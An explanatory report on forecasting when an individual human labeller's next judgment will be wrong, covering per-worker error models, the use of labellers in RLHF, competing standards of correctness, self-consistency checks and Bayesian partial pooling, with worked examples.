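# Predicting when a human labeller's next judgment will be wrong, and what per-worker models add to oversight of human feedback

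## The problem of forecasting one worker's next judgment

Companies and researchers train and test AI systems partly on human judgments. For example, a person may mark a web page as relevant or irrelevant to a search query, or pick the better of two chatbot answers. This report calls the people who make these judgments "workers", though they are also known as labellers, annotators, assessors, raters or crowd workers. Workers make mistakes, some more than others, and the same worker may do better in the first hour than in the fourth. A next-judgment forecast is an estimate, made before a particular worker answers, of the probability that the answer will be right.

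Past accuracy, the obvious basis for such a forecast, can mislead. *Predicting Next Label Quality* (Jung, Park and Lease, 2014) illustrates this with two invented workers, Alice and Bob, who each judged ten items. With 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, Alice's record is 1010101010 and Bob's is 0000101111. Both got five out of ten, so a forecaster who looks only at the totals will give each of them an even chance of being right on the eleventh item.

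The order of the answers suggests a different forecast. Alice got her tenth answer wrong, but she got the next item right after each of her four earlier errors. Bob got his tenth answer right, and he got the next item right after three of his four earlier right answers. Ten judgments are too few for certainty, so a forecaster could add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count. Alice then has a 5/6 chance of being right on the eleventh item, and Bob has a 4/6 chance. If both get it right, the same crude rule gives Alice a 1/7 chance on the twelfth and Bob a 5/7 chance. A third worker with Bob's record backwards, 1111010000, also has five right out of ten, but the rule gives that worker only a 1/3 chance of being right on the next item.

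Ten judgments are weak evidence of a pattern, and these records are tidier than real ones. But Jung and colleagues also plot two real workers, one whose errors become more frequent as the work goes on and one whose errors become less frequent. They suggest that people get tired, get bored or start doing something else at the same time, and that they also improve with practice. The time-series model they then fit can reproduce both Alice's alternation and Bob's improvement.

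### What the forecast needs

Write y₁, …, yₙ for the worker's correctness record, with each entry 1 or 0 as above, and z for anything else the forecaster knows before the worker answers, such as the topic of the next item or how long the session has lasted. The task is to estimate

P(yₙ₊₁ = 1 | y₁, …, yₙ, z).

Jung and colleagues use only the record, but there is good reason to want z as well. *Modeling annotator expertise* (Yan, Rosales and colleagues, 2010) starts from the observation that annotators may know different parts of a subject, so a worker who is dependable on one kind of item can be poor on another. The forecast for such a worker should depend on the kind of item, even within a single afternoon.

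Someone also has to mark the past judgments. The usual way is to have an expert answer some of the items, and to treat the expert's answers as correct. These are gold labels. When the person running the project slips an item with a gold label in among a worker's ordinary items, that item is a gold check: the worker answers it like any other, and the comparison with the gold label adds one entry to the correctness record. Experts are expensive, so most judgments go unchecked and the record covers only a fraction of what the worker has done. The share of checked judgments that the worker has got right so far is the running accuracy. It serves as the baseline, since a forecast that does no better than running accuracy is not worth the trouble. (Whether the gold label deserves its status is a further question, and a hard one when the worker has to say which of two essays is better.)

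### Average accuracy and true labels

Estimating a worker's average accuracy uses much of the same data as forecasting their next judgment, but it is a different task. The two tasks coincide if the worker's judgments are independent, their accuracy never changes, and nothing useful is known about the next item, because the average is then the best possible forecast. Jung and colleagues criticize earlier studies for typically assuming independence and constant accuracy. Alice and Bob illustrate the information lost by making these assumptions.

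The other task is to find the true label of an item from several workers' votes. Here the question is about the item, and it comes up only after the workers have answered. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give a small worked example. An item belongs to category 1 or category 2, and 20% of all items belong to category 1. Three workers vote, and each has known habits:

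| Worker | Chance of answering "1" when the truth is 1 | Chance of answering "1" when the truth is 2 | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.75 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Second | 0.65 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Third | 0.90 | 0.20 | 2 |

The majority favours category 1. To weigh the votes, we multiply the share of items in each category by the chance that these three workers would vote as they did if the item belonged to that category. This gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975 for category 1 and 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768 for category 2. The probability of category 1 is the first number divided by the sum of both, about 0.11, so the majority is probably wrong.

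The same table can also be used to forecast whether a worker's next answer will be right. Before the first worker has seen an item, the chance of a right answer is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.60, or 63%. The chance is 69% for the second worker and 82% for the third. These forecasts stay the same from item to item unless the forecaster learns something about the item or about how the worker is changing.

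The two tasks can differ widely. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a worker who answers "1" nine times in ten whatever the truth is. This worker's votes carry no information about any item, yet if 80% of the items belong to category 1, the worker will be right 74% of the time, and the right forecast is 74%. For a worker who is always wrong on a two-way question, the right forecast is zero, but the votes are as good as an expert's once someone reverses them. A high forecast therefore doesn't prove that a judgment is useful, and it has to be read together with how often a worker could be right without looking at the item.

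### How human judgments enter AI development

A language model first learns to continue text plausibly by training on a large amount of text. Developers then use people's judgments to make it follow instructions and avoid harm. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with a team of about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of its model GPT-3.

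OpenAI used the contractors' work in both training and evaluation. Contractors wrote demonstrations, which are examples of good answers for the model to imitate, and the demonstration set covered about 13,000 prompts. They also ranked the model's own answers, between four and nine at a time, on prompts from a set of about 33,000. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 preference pairs, each recording which of two answers the worker ranked higher. OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, which scores an answer to a given prompt, and then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Finally, workers compared the finished models' answers with those of rival versions, and these comparisons were the main evidence that the training had worked. A worker who repeatedly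 makes the same error can therefore distort both the training and the evaluation meant to detect the resulting faults.

The standard reward model rests on a formula that Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out in their statistical survey. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a worker prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

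Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Training fits the scores to make the workers' recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula has no term for who made the choice, so this pooled model treats all the judgments as if they came from one person.

A pooled model can still allow for mistakes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare short clips of simulated robots and video games. They noticed that raters sometimes made mistakes even when one clip was plainly better, so they assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. Half of the random answers will be right by luck, which leaves a 5% error rate on even the easiest pair. The model applies the same rate to every rater at all times. A per-worker model would estimate it separately for each person, perhaps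 using data from other raters when a person's record is short.

Most developers pool workers' judgments, in large part to save money. Ouyang and colleagues report that, for cost reasons, only one contractor labelled most of their comparisons, and without overlap there is little basis for comparing workers. Lambert's book on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts a smaller contract for preference data at around $500,000, so asking a second person about every pair would add substantial cost. Training also needs the reward model to give each answer a single score, and forty personal scores would leave the developer to decide whose to use. If workers err at random, independently and less than half the time, a large enough pooled dataset will still get the ordering of answers right, but more data may not correct errors that lean in one direction.

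Even when several people judge the same pair, their differences tend to be lost before training. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out that existing methods commonly turn a 3–2 vote into the same training signal as a 5–0 vote.

Developers look at individual workers when they hire. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, notes that OpenAI applied a soft cut-off to InstructGPT applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Anthropic, in work published the same year as InstructGPT, did not filter its workers by agreement, though it banned a few whose data was very poor. Once OpenAI had accepted workers, it gave their comparisons equal weight in the reward model. These workers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If every comparison had exactly one right answer, at least one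 person would be wrong in each disagreement, so the average error rate would be at least about 14%. That is a strong assumption, but an error rate of that size is worth forecasting.

### From patient records to preference data

Per-worker models are much older than the work described above. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often individual observers make errors in compiling patient records when nobody knows the patient's true response. The method starts with a provisional guess at the true answers, such as one based on the votes. It scores each observer against that guess, then makes a new guess in which each observer's answers count according to that observer's estimated errors, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. The result is a table of error rates for each observer, like those for the three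 voters above.

Crowdsourcing renewed interest in the Dawid and Skene model, because platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk let researchers buy thousands of small judgments from strangers whose reliability varied. Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to judgments about word meanings, with up to 25 workers per item. They got labels with a stated degree of certainty at less than half the cost of the conventional approach with trained annotators.

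None of this used the order of the judgments. Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider (2010) did, in *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy*. They tracked how each annotator's accuracy changed over time and used the latest estimate to choose whom to ask next. Jung and colleagues later objected that this work relied entirely on simulation and assumed the same simple kind of drift for every annotator. Their own 2014 test used real workers' judgments of whether web pages were relevant to search queries. Those judgments are narrow and can be checked against an expert's answer, so the result may not carry over to choosing between two chatbot answers.

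Interest in individual workers has returned now that preference pairs are used to help train language models. Huang and colleagues give each annotator a Dawid and Skene table for three possible verdicts (the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie) and average the chances of a correct verdict into one reliability score. This score estimates average accuracy over the whole dataset, so Alice and Bob would again score equally if their errors were of the same kinds. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists annotator drift, meaning labels that change over time, among the common sources of error in preference data, and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. These can detect drift, but a forecast would also have to estimate the probability that the next answer is wrong.

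### What a forecast could be used for

Jung and colleagues intended their forecasts for routing. If a platform can estimate who is likely to get the next item right, it can send the item to that person. Routing requires a forecast before anyone starts work, while a forecast used for review can come a little later. A team with time to recheck one judgment in twenty can use forecasts to choose the judgments most likely to be wrong.

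Weighting annotators is less of a forecasting problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes scoring each annotator's reliability from the consistency of their answers and multiplying their contribution to the reward model's training loss by that score, so that erratic workers count for less. The whole dataset is usually in by the time anyone trains a reward model, so an estimate of whether Bob's fifth judgment was right can also draw on his sixth to tenth. There is no reason to restrict it to what a forecaster could have known at the time.

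The remaining use of these forecasts is to train the workers themselves. When a worker's predicted accuracy falls, a supervisor might suggest a break or assign a few practice items with the answers explained. The prediction alone is not enough to guide training, because a supervisor cannot tell from it what the worker has misunderstood.

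## Deciding what counts as a wrong judgment

To mark a worker's judgment right or wrong, someone must first decide what the right answer was, and reasonable methods of deciding can give opposite results. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four workers judged whether a second sentence follows from a first. In one item, the first sentence put the price of a newspaper preprint as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second claimed that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two workers said the first sentence leaves the matter open. One thought it supports the second sentence, and one thought it contradicts it because the text gives a price of 5 or 6 cents, not $5.

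At least a month later, the four reviewed all the answers and explanations without knowing who had written them. Two of the three colleagues accepted the explanation for "contradicts", but the worker who wrote it now rejected it. The judgment was therefore wrong by the vote count and by the worker's own second review, but right by the colleagues' review.

### Four standards of correctness

An expert's gold label is the usual standard. It works best when the expert knows something the worker may not, such as the correct dose of a drug or the developer's policy on refusing requests. Each check takes expert time, and where two answers differ mainly in style, a judgment marked wrong may only reflect a difference in taste between the worker and the expert. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Humans Help LLMs* that a company that can pay experts to inspect hundreds of judgments per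 worker could have the experts do the labelling instead, and would then need a way to assess them.

The majority judgment of other workers can be used in place of the expert's. This requires several judgments on each item, and developers of preference data often buy only one. A worker who notices something the others missed gets a 0, while a mistake that most workers share counts as correct. Collecting more votes may not resolve the disagreement either. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a paper on detecting sexism in Arabic dialects, cites earlier work on sentence pairs like the one about preprints. In that work, disagreement persisted as researchers collected more ratings, and noise alone could not explain it.

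Showing a worker the same item twice is cheaper than asking an expert, since it takes only one more ordinary judgment. Comparing the two answers exposes guesses and slips that the worker doesn't repeat, but misses any mistake the worker makes both times.

Sometimes a later event shows whether a judgment was wrong. If a worker judged which of two programs was correct, someone can run both. The result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it may arrive after the worker has left the project. Some judgments, such as which of two condolence letters is kinder, can't be tested this way. Liu and colleagues argue that the trained AI model's performance is a poor guide to how well any one worker judges, because it comes late, is noisy, and reflects data from many workers and often from other AI systems.

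### Separating mistakes from disagreement

A 0 in the record can have several causes. The worker may have slipped, for instance by pressing the wrong key when tired. They may lack the skill to see the right answer, or they may have misread the instructions. They may also hold a defensible view that differs from the checker's, which is not an error. For each cause, the table shows the typical entry under three of the standards for a two-way question.

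| Cause | Expert's label | Majority of others | Worker's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 0 | 0 | Usually 0 |
| Lack of skill | 0 | 0, unless most others lack it too | 1 if the error repeats, even odds if the worker guesses |
| Misread instructions | 0 | 0, unless most others misread them too | 1 |
| Defensible disagreement | 0 if the expert takes the other side | 0 if the worker is in the minority | 1 |

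A worker who disagrees with the expert twice in the same way has probably not slipped, but we can't tell from the two answers alone which of the other three causes is at work. One way to find out is to clarify the instructions. If the disagreement goes away, the worker had probably misread the old ones. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes disagreement that a project can generally resolve by fixing mistakes or clarifying the task from disagreement that comes from workers' own beliefs and experience.

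Another way is to ask workers for their reasons, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did. They count a label as an error if none of the explanations for it survives review by the person who wrote it. Their four workers wrote 1,933 explanations for 500 items and later stood by 89% of them. Of the 878 different labels that the items received, 129 were errors by this definition, or about 15%. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. It rose from 0.35 to 0.50 once they removed the labels that workers had disowned, and the items still had 1.5 labels each on average. Admitted errors therefore explain part of the disagreement, and a good deal remains that workers defend on reflection. (Removing what colleagues rejected raised agreement to 0.69, but that filter removes disagreement almost by design.)

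We shouldn't assume these rates hold for ordinary data, because the researchers drew their items from a collection on which earlier workers had disagreed. The definition also relies on workers' honesty and judgment. A worker may abandon a sound answer after reading three colleagues who disagreed, or stubbornly keep a bad one.

Even so, the dataset can test how well other people identify errors that a worker will later admit. The researchers ranked the labels by how little support each had from the workers' colleagues, who had read the explanations. Of the 100 most suspect labels, 47 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random 100. The figure was 46 for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and only 35 for a ranking by the votes of 100 crowd workers. If a project used these majorities to mark its workers' judgments, it would mark as wrong many that the workers would still defend.

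The choice of standard also affects whether a per-worker model can detect anything. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same judgments with a model that separates item difficulty, the worker's lasting tendencies, and passing conditions such as fatigue. It fitted the model once with the workers' consensus as the standard and once with each worker's own later review.

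Their estimates, converted from odds to probabilities, give a typical worker on a typical item about an 18% chance of error when judged against the consensus. That chance rises to about 23% for a worker one standard deviation more error-prone than average, and to about 32% for an item one standard deviation harder. When answers are judged by the worker's own review, the typical chance of error is about 7%. It rises to about 21% for a worker one standard deviation worse than average, while the item makes almost no difference. Ambiguous items had nine times the odds of an error against the consensus, yet workers were less likely to judge their own answers to them wrong on review. A forecaster therefore mainly needs information about the item if consensus defines an error, but about the worker if self-review does.

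With only four workers, the estimated spread between workers is uncertain, and Chew and colleagues derived their measure of ambiguity from the same judgments it was meant to explain. They also found that some pairs of workers regularly accepted each other's reasoning more than other pairs did. They caution that such a pair may share a bad shortcut, such as relying too much on words that appear in both sentences, rather than a legitimate point of view.

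An admitted error can still be useful as training data. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) trained small language models on these labels to predict how 100 crowd workers would split their votes on other sentence pairs. Removing the labels that workers had taken back lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, from 0.58 to 0.55 for one model and from 0.62 to 0.61 for the other. Removing the labels that larger language models judged unsupported raised the score in every version they tried, to as much as 0.64 and 0.68, though the predicted vote shares mostly got no closer to the real ones. Perhaps the crowd makes the same mistakes as the four workers, so training on those mistakes helps a model predict the crowd. Whatever the reason, a developer who graded workers by the trained model's performance would have rewarded some judgments that the workers took back.

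When nobody has collected explanations, a worker's habits may help identify which votes are mistakes. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which deals with arguments that leave a step unstated, treats votes that are unusual for the worker who cast them as the most likely to reflect inconsistent work rather than disagreement. For example, if a worker who almost always applies a strict test passes a doubtful case, that vote is worth rechecking. But this method can also flag a correct vote on an unusual item, and it misses any bias that a worker applies consistently.

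This matters more for preference pairs, where defensible disagreement is common. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that workers in two preference datasets often split over the layout of an answer, personal taste, or whether the AI system should have refused. Some answers contained errors that were hard to detect or that some workers took more seriously than others. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports an earlier finding that workers disagreed on more than 30% of examples in two such datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and that annotation error alone explained fewer than 25% of those cases.

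That finding weakens the previous section's estimate that InstructGPT's workers were wrong at least 14% of the time on average, because the estimate assumed that every comparison has one right answer. If only a quarter of their disagreements involved an error, the minimum would drop to between 3% and 4%. The true rate could still be higher, since workers can also agree on a wrong answer.

### How many judgments an expert must inspect

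Liu and colleagues model what an expert can learn about a worker when preferences differ legitimately. The worker attends to each pair with probability η, which represents commitment to the task, and otherwise picks an answer at random. An attentive worker chooses like a random member of the population, so if 70% of people prefer answer A, the worker picks A with probability 0.7. The aim is to estimate η without penalizing honest differences of taste.

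Let p be the probability that an attentive worker prefers A, and pₑ the probability that the expert does. For that pair, define

c = 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½).

If both probabilities are 0.9, c is 0.64. If both are 0.6, it is only 0.04, and if the expert leans the opposite way from the worker, it is negative. The average over all pairs is c̄. It is high when most pairs are clear-cut and the worker and expert tend to prefer the same answers. An attentive worker agrees with the expert with probability (1 + c̄)/2, and a guessing worker with probability ½. Weighting these by η and 1 − η gives

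P(agreement with the expert) = (1 + c̄η)/2.

On pairs that split people 60 to 40, a fully attentive worker and a fully attentive expert will agree only 52% of the time. The formula contains only the product of c̄ and η, so agreement alone can't separate them. A 65% agreement rate fits both a fully attentive worker with c̄ = 0.3 and a worker who guesses half the time with c̄ = 0.6. A developer has to estimate c̄ another way, for example from workers known to be diligent.

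Suppose that c̄ is known and a developer wants to tell a worker with η = 0.8 from one with η = 1, with at most a 5% chance of error in each direction. Write p₀ and p₁ for the two agreement rates that the formula predicts. The normal approximation to the number of items needed is

n ≈ [1.645 × (√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

| c̄ | Agreement at η = 0.8 | Agreement at η = 1 | Items needed |
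|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 62% | 65% | about 2,800 |
| 0.6 | 74% | 80% | about 530 |
| 0.9 | 86% | 95% | about 107 |

Liu and colleagues estimate how many items per worker must be inspected on four preference datasets. On three of them, PKU, HelpSteer and Ultra, inspecting 100 to 500 items would reduce the combined chance of error to a reasonable level. Skywork, where the better answer is usually obvious, requires far fewer. These figures come from a lower bound on the error of any possible test, including one that is given the exact division of opinion on every pair and can give more weight to the clear ones. A real project that simply counts agreements weights all pairs equally, so it may need more items. If a worker produces 1,000 judgments a week and the developer wants to assess the worker weekly, an expert would have to redo a large part of the work. Developers can check workers on clearer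 pairs, which raises c̄, but a worker who is attentive on easy pairs may still guess on hard ones.

Guessing is also the only kind of fault this model includes. A careful worker who misunderstands the policy on medical advice has η = 1 and a low c̄. Anyone who computes this worker's η from the agreement rate, using a c̄ taken from other workers, will conclude that the worker isn't paying attention.

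### Asking the same worker twice

Self-consistency monitoring puts some items in front of the worker a second time and counts how often the two answers match. Liu and colleagues assume that a guessing worker matches half the time. An attentive worker matches with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ measures honest inconsistency, so δ = 0.1 means that a careful worker contradicts themselves on 5% of repeated items. Overall,

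P(agreement with oneself) = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2.

This is the same formula as for the expert, but with 1 − δ in place of c̄. With δ = 0.1, the developer in the example needs about 107 repeats, regardless of how much other people disagree about the items. Checking self-consistency is more informative than checking against an expert when 1 − δ exceeds c̄. Liu and colleagues expect this to be typical of preference data, because a committed worker should be fairly consistent, while experts and workers often disagree.

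The derivation assumes that a worker who attends the first time also attends the second time. If attention is instead independent between the two showings, the answers match more often than chance only when the worker attends both times, so η² should replace η. A worker with η = 0.8 would then look like one with η = 0.64. Memory can raise the estimate, because a worker who recognizes the item can repeat an old guess. A longer gap between the two showings reduces this problem but delays the result.

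A more serious objection is that a worker can be consistently wrong. Someone who always picks the longer answer will be perfectly consistent, and so will someone who steadily favours flattery or has misread the instructions. Swapping the order of the two answers catches a worker who always picks the first one, but not one who always picks the longer one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of workers who take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive, or practical. Each can apply their own reading faithfully and pass every consistency check. Self-consistency can therefore reveal careless work, but a high score is weak evidence that the judgments are correct.

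We also can't assume that δ is small. Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency in PRISM, where people rate AI responses, and PluriHarms, where they rate how harmful a prompt is. Both use a 100-point scale. They used software to find pairs of items with similar meanings that the same worker had rated, and called the worker inconsistent on a pair if the two scores were at least 15 points apart.

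| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of similar items | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Median worker's rate of inconsistency | 56% | 37% |

The researchers conclude that typical workers are routinely inconsistent, but the PRISM rates are hard to interpret. If the 20% and the 56% cover the same workers, a minority must have supplied most of the pairs and judged them consistently, and many of the others probably had only a few pairs each, too few for a personal rate to mean much.

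In PluriHarms, only three of the seven prompt pairs were equivalent in meaning. In the other four, one prompt was more harmful than the other, so some of the gaps between scores may be justified. On the equivalent pairs, 71% of the paired scores were within 15 points of each other, but 17% differed by more than 30. One worker gave 100 to a request for help in disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request in different words.

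Some of the PRISM cases are harder to excuse because the worker rated the same response to the same prompt each time. The researchers found 44 such cases with a gap of at least 15 points. One worker scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 to "non-attitudes", meaning answers from people who have no real opinion, and 14 to preferences that people make up on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. These categories are informed guesses about what the workers were thinking, because the researchers sorted the cases largely by content, on the view that a greeting gives nobody a basis for a firm opinion. Inattention would also explain many of the cases, but Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among workers who pass attention checks.

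Many of these gaps wouldn't reverse a choice between two answers, so they can't be converted directly into δ. But if attentive workers reversed their choices on a third of repeated pairs, δ would be ⅔, and a repeat would give the developer barely more information than an expert check at c̄ = 0.3. Reversals are also likely to be most common on close pairs, where self-consistency was supposed to have the advantage over experts.

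Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the less consistent half of the workers in PluriHarms were more lenient, giving harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent workers reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers take this as evidence that inconsistency is more than random noise. But random noise could produce some of the same pattern if most of the prompts deserve high scores, because a careless rating then has more room to be too low than too high.

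### What "wrong" means depends on the worker's role

The choice between these standards depends partly on why the developer is asking people. Coyne distinguishes three roles a worker may have: extending the designers' own judgments to new cases, providing evidence, or exercising authority over how the system should behave.

If a worker's job is to extend the designers' judgments, the worker is wrong whenever the designers would have answered differently. OpenAI's researchers took this approach with InstructGPT and said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Gold labels written by the designers are the natural check. If the worker and the designers disagree about whether a joke is offensive, the worker's judgment counts as wrong, even if most of the public would agree with it.

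When workers provide evidence about facts, a judgment is wrong if it doesn't match the facts. The designers' gold label is only more evidence, and a nurse who rejects it on a question about wound care may well be right. Agreement between workers is useful because independent people judging the same fact should tend to converge. Coyne places Anthropic's early work in the evidence category because Anthropic mostly let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

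The evidence may instead concern what the public thinks. A worker who predicts that most people would find an answer offensive is wrong if a good survey finds that they wouldn't. But a worker who reports a personal view, as one member of a representative sample, isn't wrong for being in the minority. Coyne advises against checking this kind of evidence with gold labels or agreement between workers, because a sample that reflects the public's views should also reflect its disagreements.

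The authority role is even less like an ordinary test. The workers resemble a small legislature, and their decisions count because of who they are and how the developer chose them. Coyne thinks this requires a random or representative group and a developer who has agreed to be bound by its decisions to some degree. Members can still err by pressing the wrong button or voting without reading the answers. Coyne also thinks their discretion has limits, so a vote that goes beyond any reasonable meaning of "harmful" is an error too. Within those limits, voting against the designers' views is not an error. Checking workers for self-consistency still makes sense, because it can reveal votes that don't express a settled view without requiring anyone to agree with the designers.

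Developers often leave the workers' role unclear. Coyne notes that OpenAI told its workers to make sure answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, without explaining whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. Instructions like these may cause some of the disagreement between workers. A 0 in the record may mean only that the worker and the person checking answered different questions.

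Coyne recommends splitting the task into parts and choosing a role for each. For a chatbot's answer to a medical question, a clinician could check judgments of accuracy, the designers could check judgments about company policy, and a representative group could decide on tone, where the only test would be to repeat items. Each part would then need its own record of which judgments were correct.

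## Estimating a worker's error rate from a few checks

Suppose a worker gets eight out of ten gold checks right. If the worker is stationary, meaning that their accuracy and pattern of errors stay the same over time, the obvious forecast for the next judgment is their running accuracy, 80%. But ten checks give only a rough estimate. The exact 95% confidence interval (the Clopper–Pearson interval) runs from 44.4% to 97.5%, so the worker could be less accurate than a coin flip or almost always right. A worker whose true accuracy is at the lower limit has a 2.5% chance of getting eight or more right, and one at the upper limit has a 2.5% chance of getting eight or fewer.

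The usual textbook shortcut, 0.8 ± 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10), gives 55% to 105%, so it isn't safe for records this short. The Wilson interval is a better approximation and gives 49% to 94%. Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014), in *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence*, use it in their method for deciding when a worker's record is long enough to act on. They compare a worker who made one error in three tasks with another who made ten in 30. Both have an estimated error rate of one third, but the exact interval is 1% to 91% for the first worker and 17% to 53% for the second. Even 80 right out of 100 leaves a range of 71% to 87%. (Passonneau and Carpenter give roughly 74% to 86% for that case, which is too narrow for a 95% interval.)

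### Borrowing from other workers

An interval shows which accuracies fit the record, but a forecast needs a single probability. One way to get it is to start with a prior, a curve showing how plausible each accuracy was before the checks, and update it with the results. The prior is usually a Beta distribution, because its two parameters act like counts of imaginary right and wrong answers. A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. Eight right answers and two wrong ones change it to Beta(9, 3), whose mean is 9/12, or 75%, with a 95% range of 48% to 94%. Alice's and Bob's forecasts came from the same rule of adding one success and one failure.

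*Learning to Predict the Wisdom of Crowds* (Ertekin, Hirsh and Rudin, 2012) uses a more general version, (a + K)/(c + 2K), for a worker who has agreed with the crowd a times out of c. A larger K moves the estimate closer to one half, especially when c is small. *A Light-weight, Effective and Efficient Model for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses the peak of the Beta curve instead of its mean, which under a uniform prior returns the estimate to the raw rate of 80%. The mean is the right choice for forecasting the next judgment because it averages over all the accuracies the worker might have.

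The uniform prior rarely describes a workforce well, because it makes an accuracy of 5% as plausible as one of 85%. A developer who has checked other workers can use their records to choose a better prior. Suppose those records suggest an average accuracy of 85%, with true accuracies spread around it by a standard deviation of about 8 points. Beta(17, 3) fits that description and counts as 20 imaginary judgments, 17 of them right. Adding the worker's own ten gives Beta(25, 5), with a mean of 83% and a 95% range of 68% to 94%. Compared with the result from the uniform prior, the forecast has risen above the worker's own average, and the range has narrowed by almost half.

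This is reasonable because scores on a few checks depend partly on luck. If every worker in this workforce got ten checks, true differences between workers would contribute 0.0061 to the variance in scores, and luck would contribute 0.121/10, or 0.0121. Luck would therefore account for two thirds of the variance, so the best guess is that it also accounts for two thirds of any one worker's distance from the average. Moving our worker two thirds of the way from 80% to 85% gives 83%. With n checks, luck's share of the variance is 20/(20 + n). After 100 checks it is a sixth, so a worker with 80 right out of 100 gets a forecast of 81%.

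The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error of three estimates of a worker's accuracy, in percentage points, when the prior describes the workforce correctly.

| Checks per worker | Worker's own record only | Average of all workers only | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.6 | 7.8 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 7.8 | 6.4 |
| 50 | 4.9 | 7.8 | 4.2 |
| 200 | 2.5 | 7.8 | 2.3 |

With ten checks per worker, a developer would do better to give everyone the same forecast than to rely on each worker's running accuracy alone. Running accuracy becomes the better guide only after 20 checks. Combining the two, which statisticians call partial pooling, beats both at every record length, but by 200 checks the other workers' data adds almost nothing.

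The developer has to estimate how much error rates vary between workers, and a small workforce provides little data for this. A tutorial for Stan, a language for statistical models, illustrates the problem with 18 baseball players who had each batted 45 times. The best had hit 40% of the time, partial pooling lowered his estimate to 32%, and he hit about 35% over the rest of the season. Across all 18 players, the raw averages missed the later results by about 7 percentage points and the partially pooled estimates by about 4, though giving every player the overall average would have done about as well. With so few players, the data were consistent with priors equivalent to anything from about 25 to 210 imaginary at-bats, and a prior with a different shape put the top player's estimate at 29% instead of 32%.

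A single smooth prior can also misdescribe the workforce. Suppose 5% of workers guess, while the accuracies of the rest follow Beta(17, 3). If a worker gets four out of ten right, the smooth prior alone gives a forecast of 70% accuracy. Allowing for guessers gives about a 61% chance that this worker is one of them and lowers the forecast to 58%. Using colleagues' results to estimate a worker's accuracy may also be harder to defend when the worker's job depends on it, because other people's mistakes can lower a good worker's estimate.

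Recent studies of sparse labels support borrowing information across workers. *Bayesian modeling of multi-species labeling errors in ecological studies* (2024) estimates how well annotators identify species in recordings. It finds that models which share information across annotators generally do better when each recording has few annotations, and depend less on a well-chosen prior. With very few annotations, a simple model estimated annotators' skill better than one that correctly allowed for species occurring together. In *QuMAB* (2025), a neural network learns each annotator's habits and the correlations between annotators. With 40% of the annotations removed at random, its performance fell by 20%, compared with 27% for the best competing method. The network predicts what each annotator would answer, so this result doesn't directly show that borrowing helps predict whether the answer will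 be right.

### Telling a 90% worker from an 80% worker

A developer who wants to keep workers at 90% accuracy and retrain those at 80% needs far more than ten checks. Eight right out of ten is only about 1.6 times as likely from an 80% worker as from a 90% worker. To limit the chance of error to 5% in each direction, the normal approximation gives

n ≈ [1.645 × (√(0.8 × 0.2) + √(0.9 × 0.1)) / 0.1]² ≈ 133.

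Larger differences in accuracy take far fewer checks to detect. It takes about 470 checks to distinguish a worker who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 85% of the time, about 40 if the second worker is right 70% of the time, and about a dozen if the second worker is guessing on a two-way question. Ten checks are therefore a fair screen for guessing, but too few to rank competent workers.

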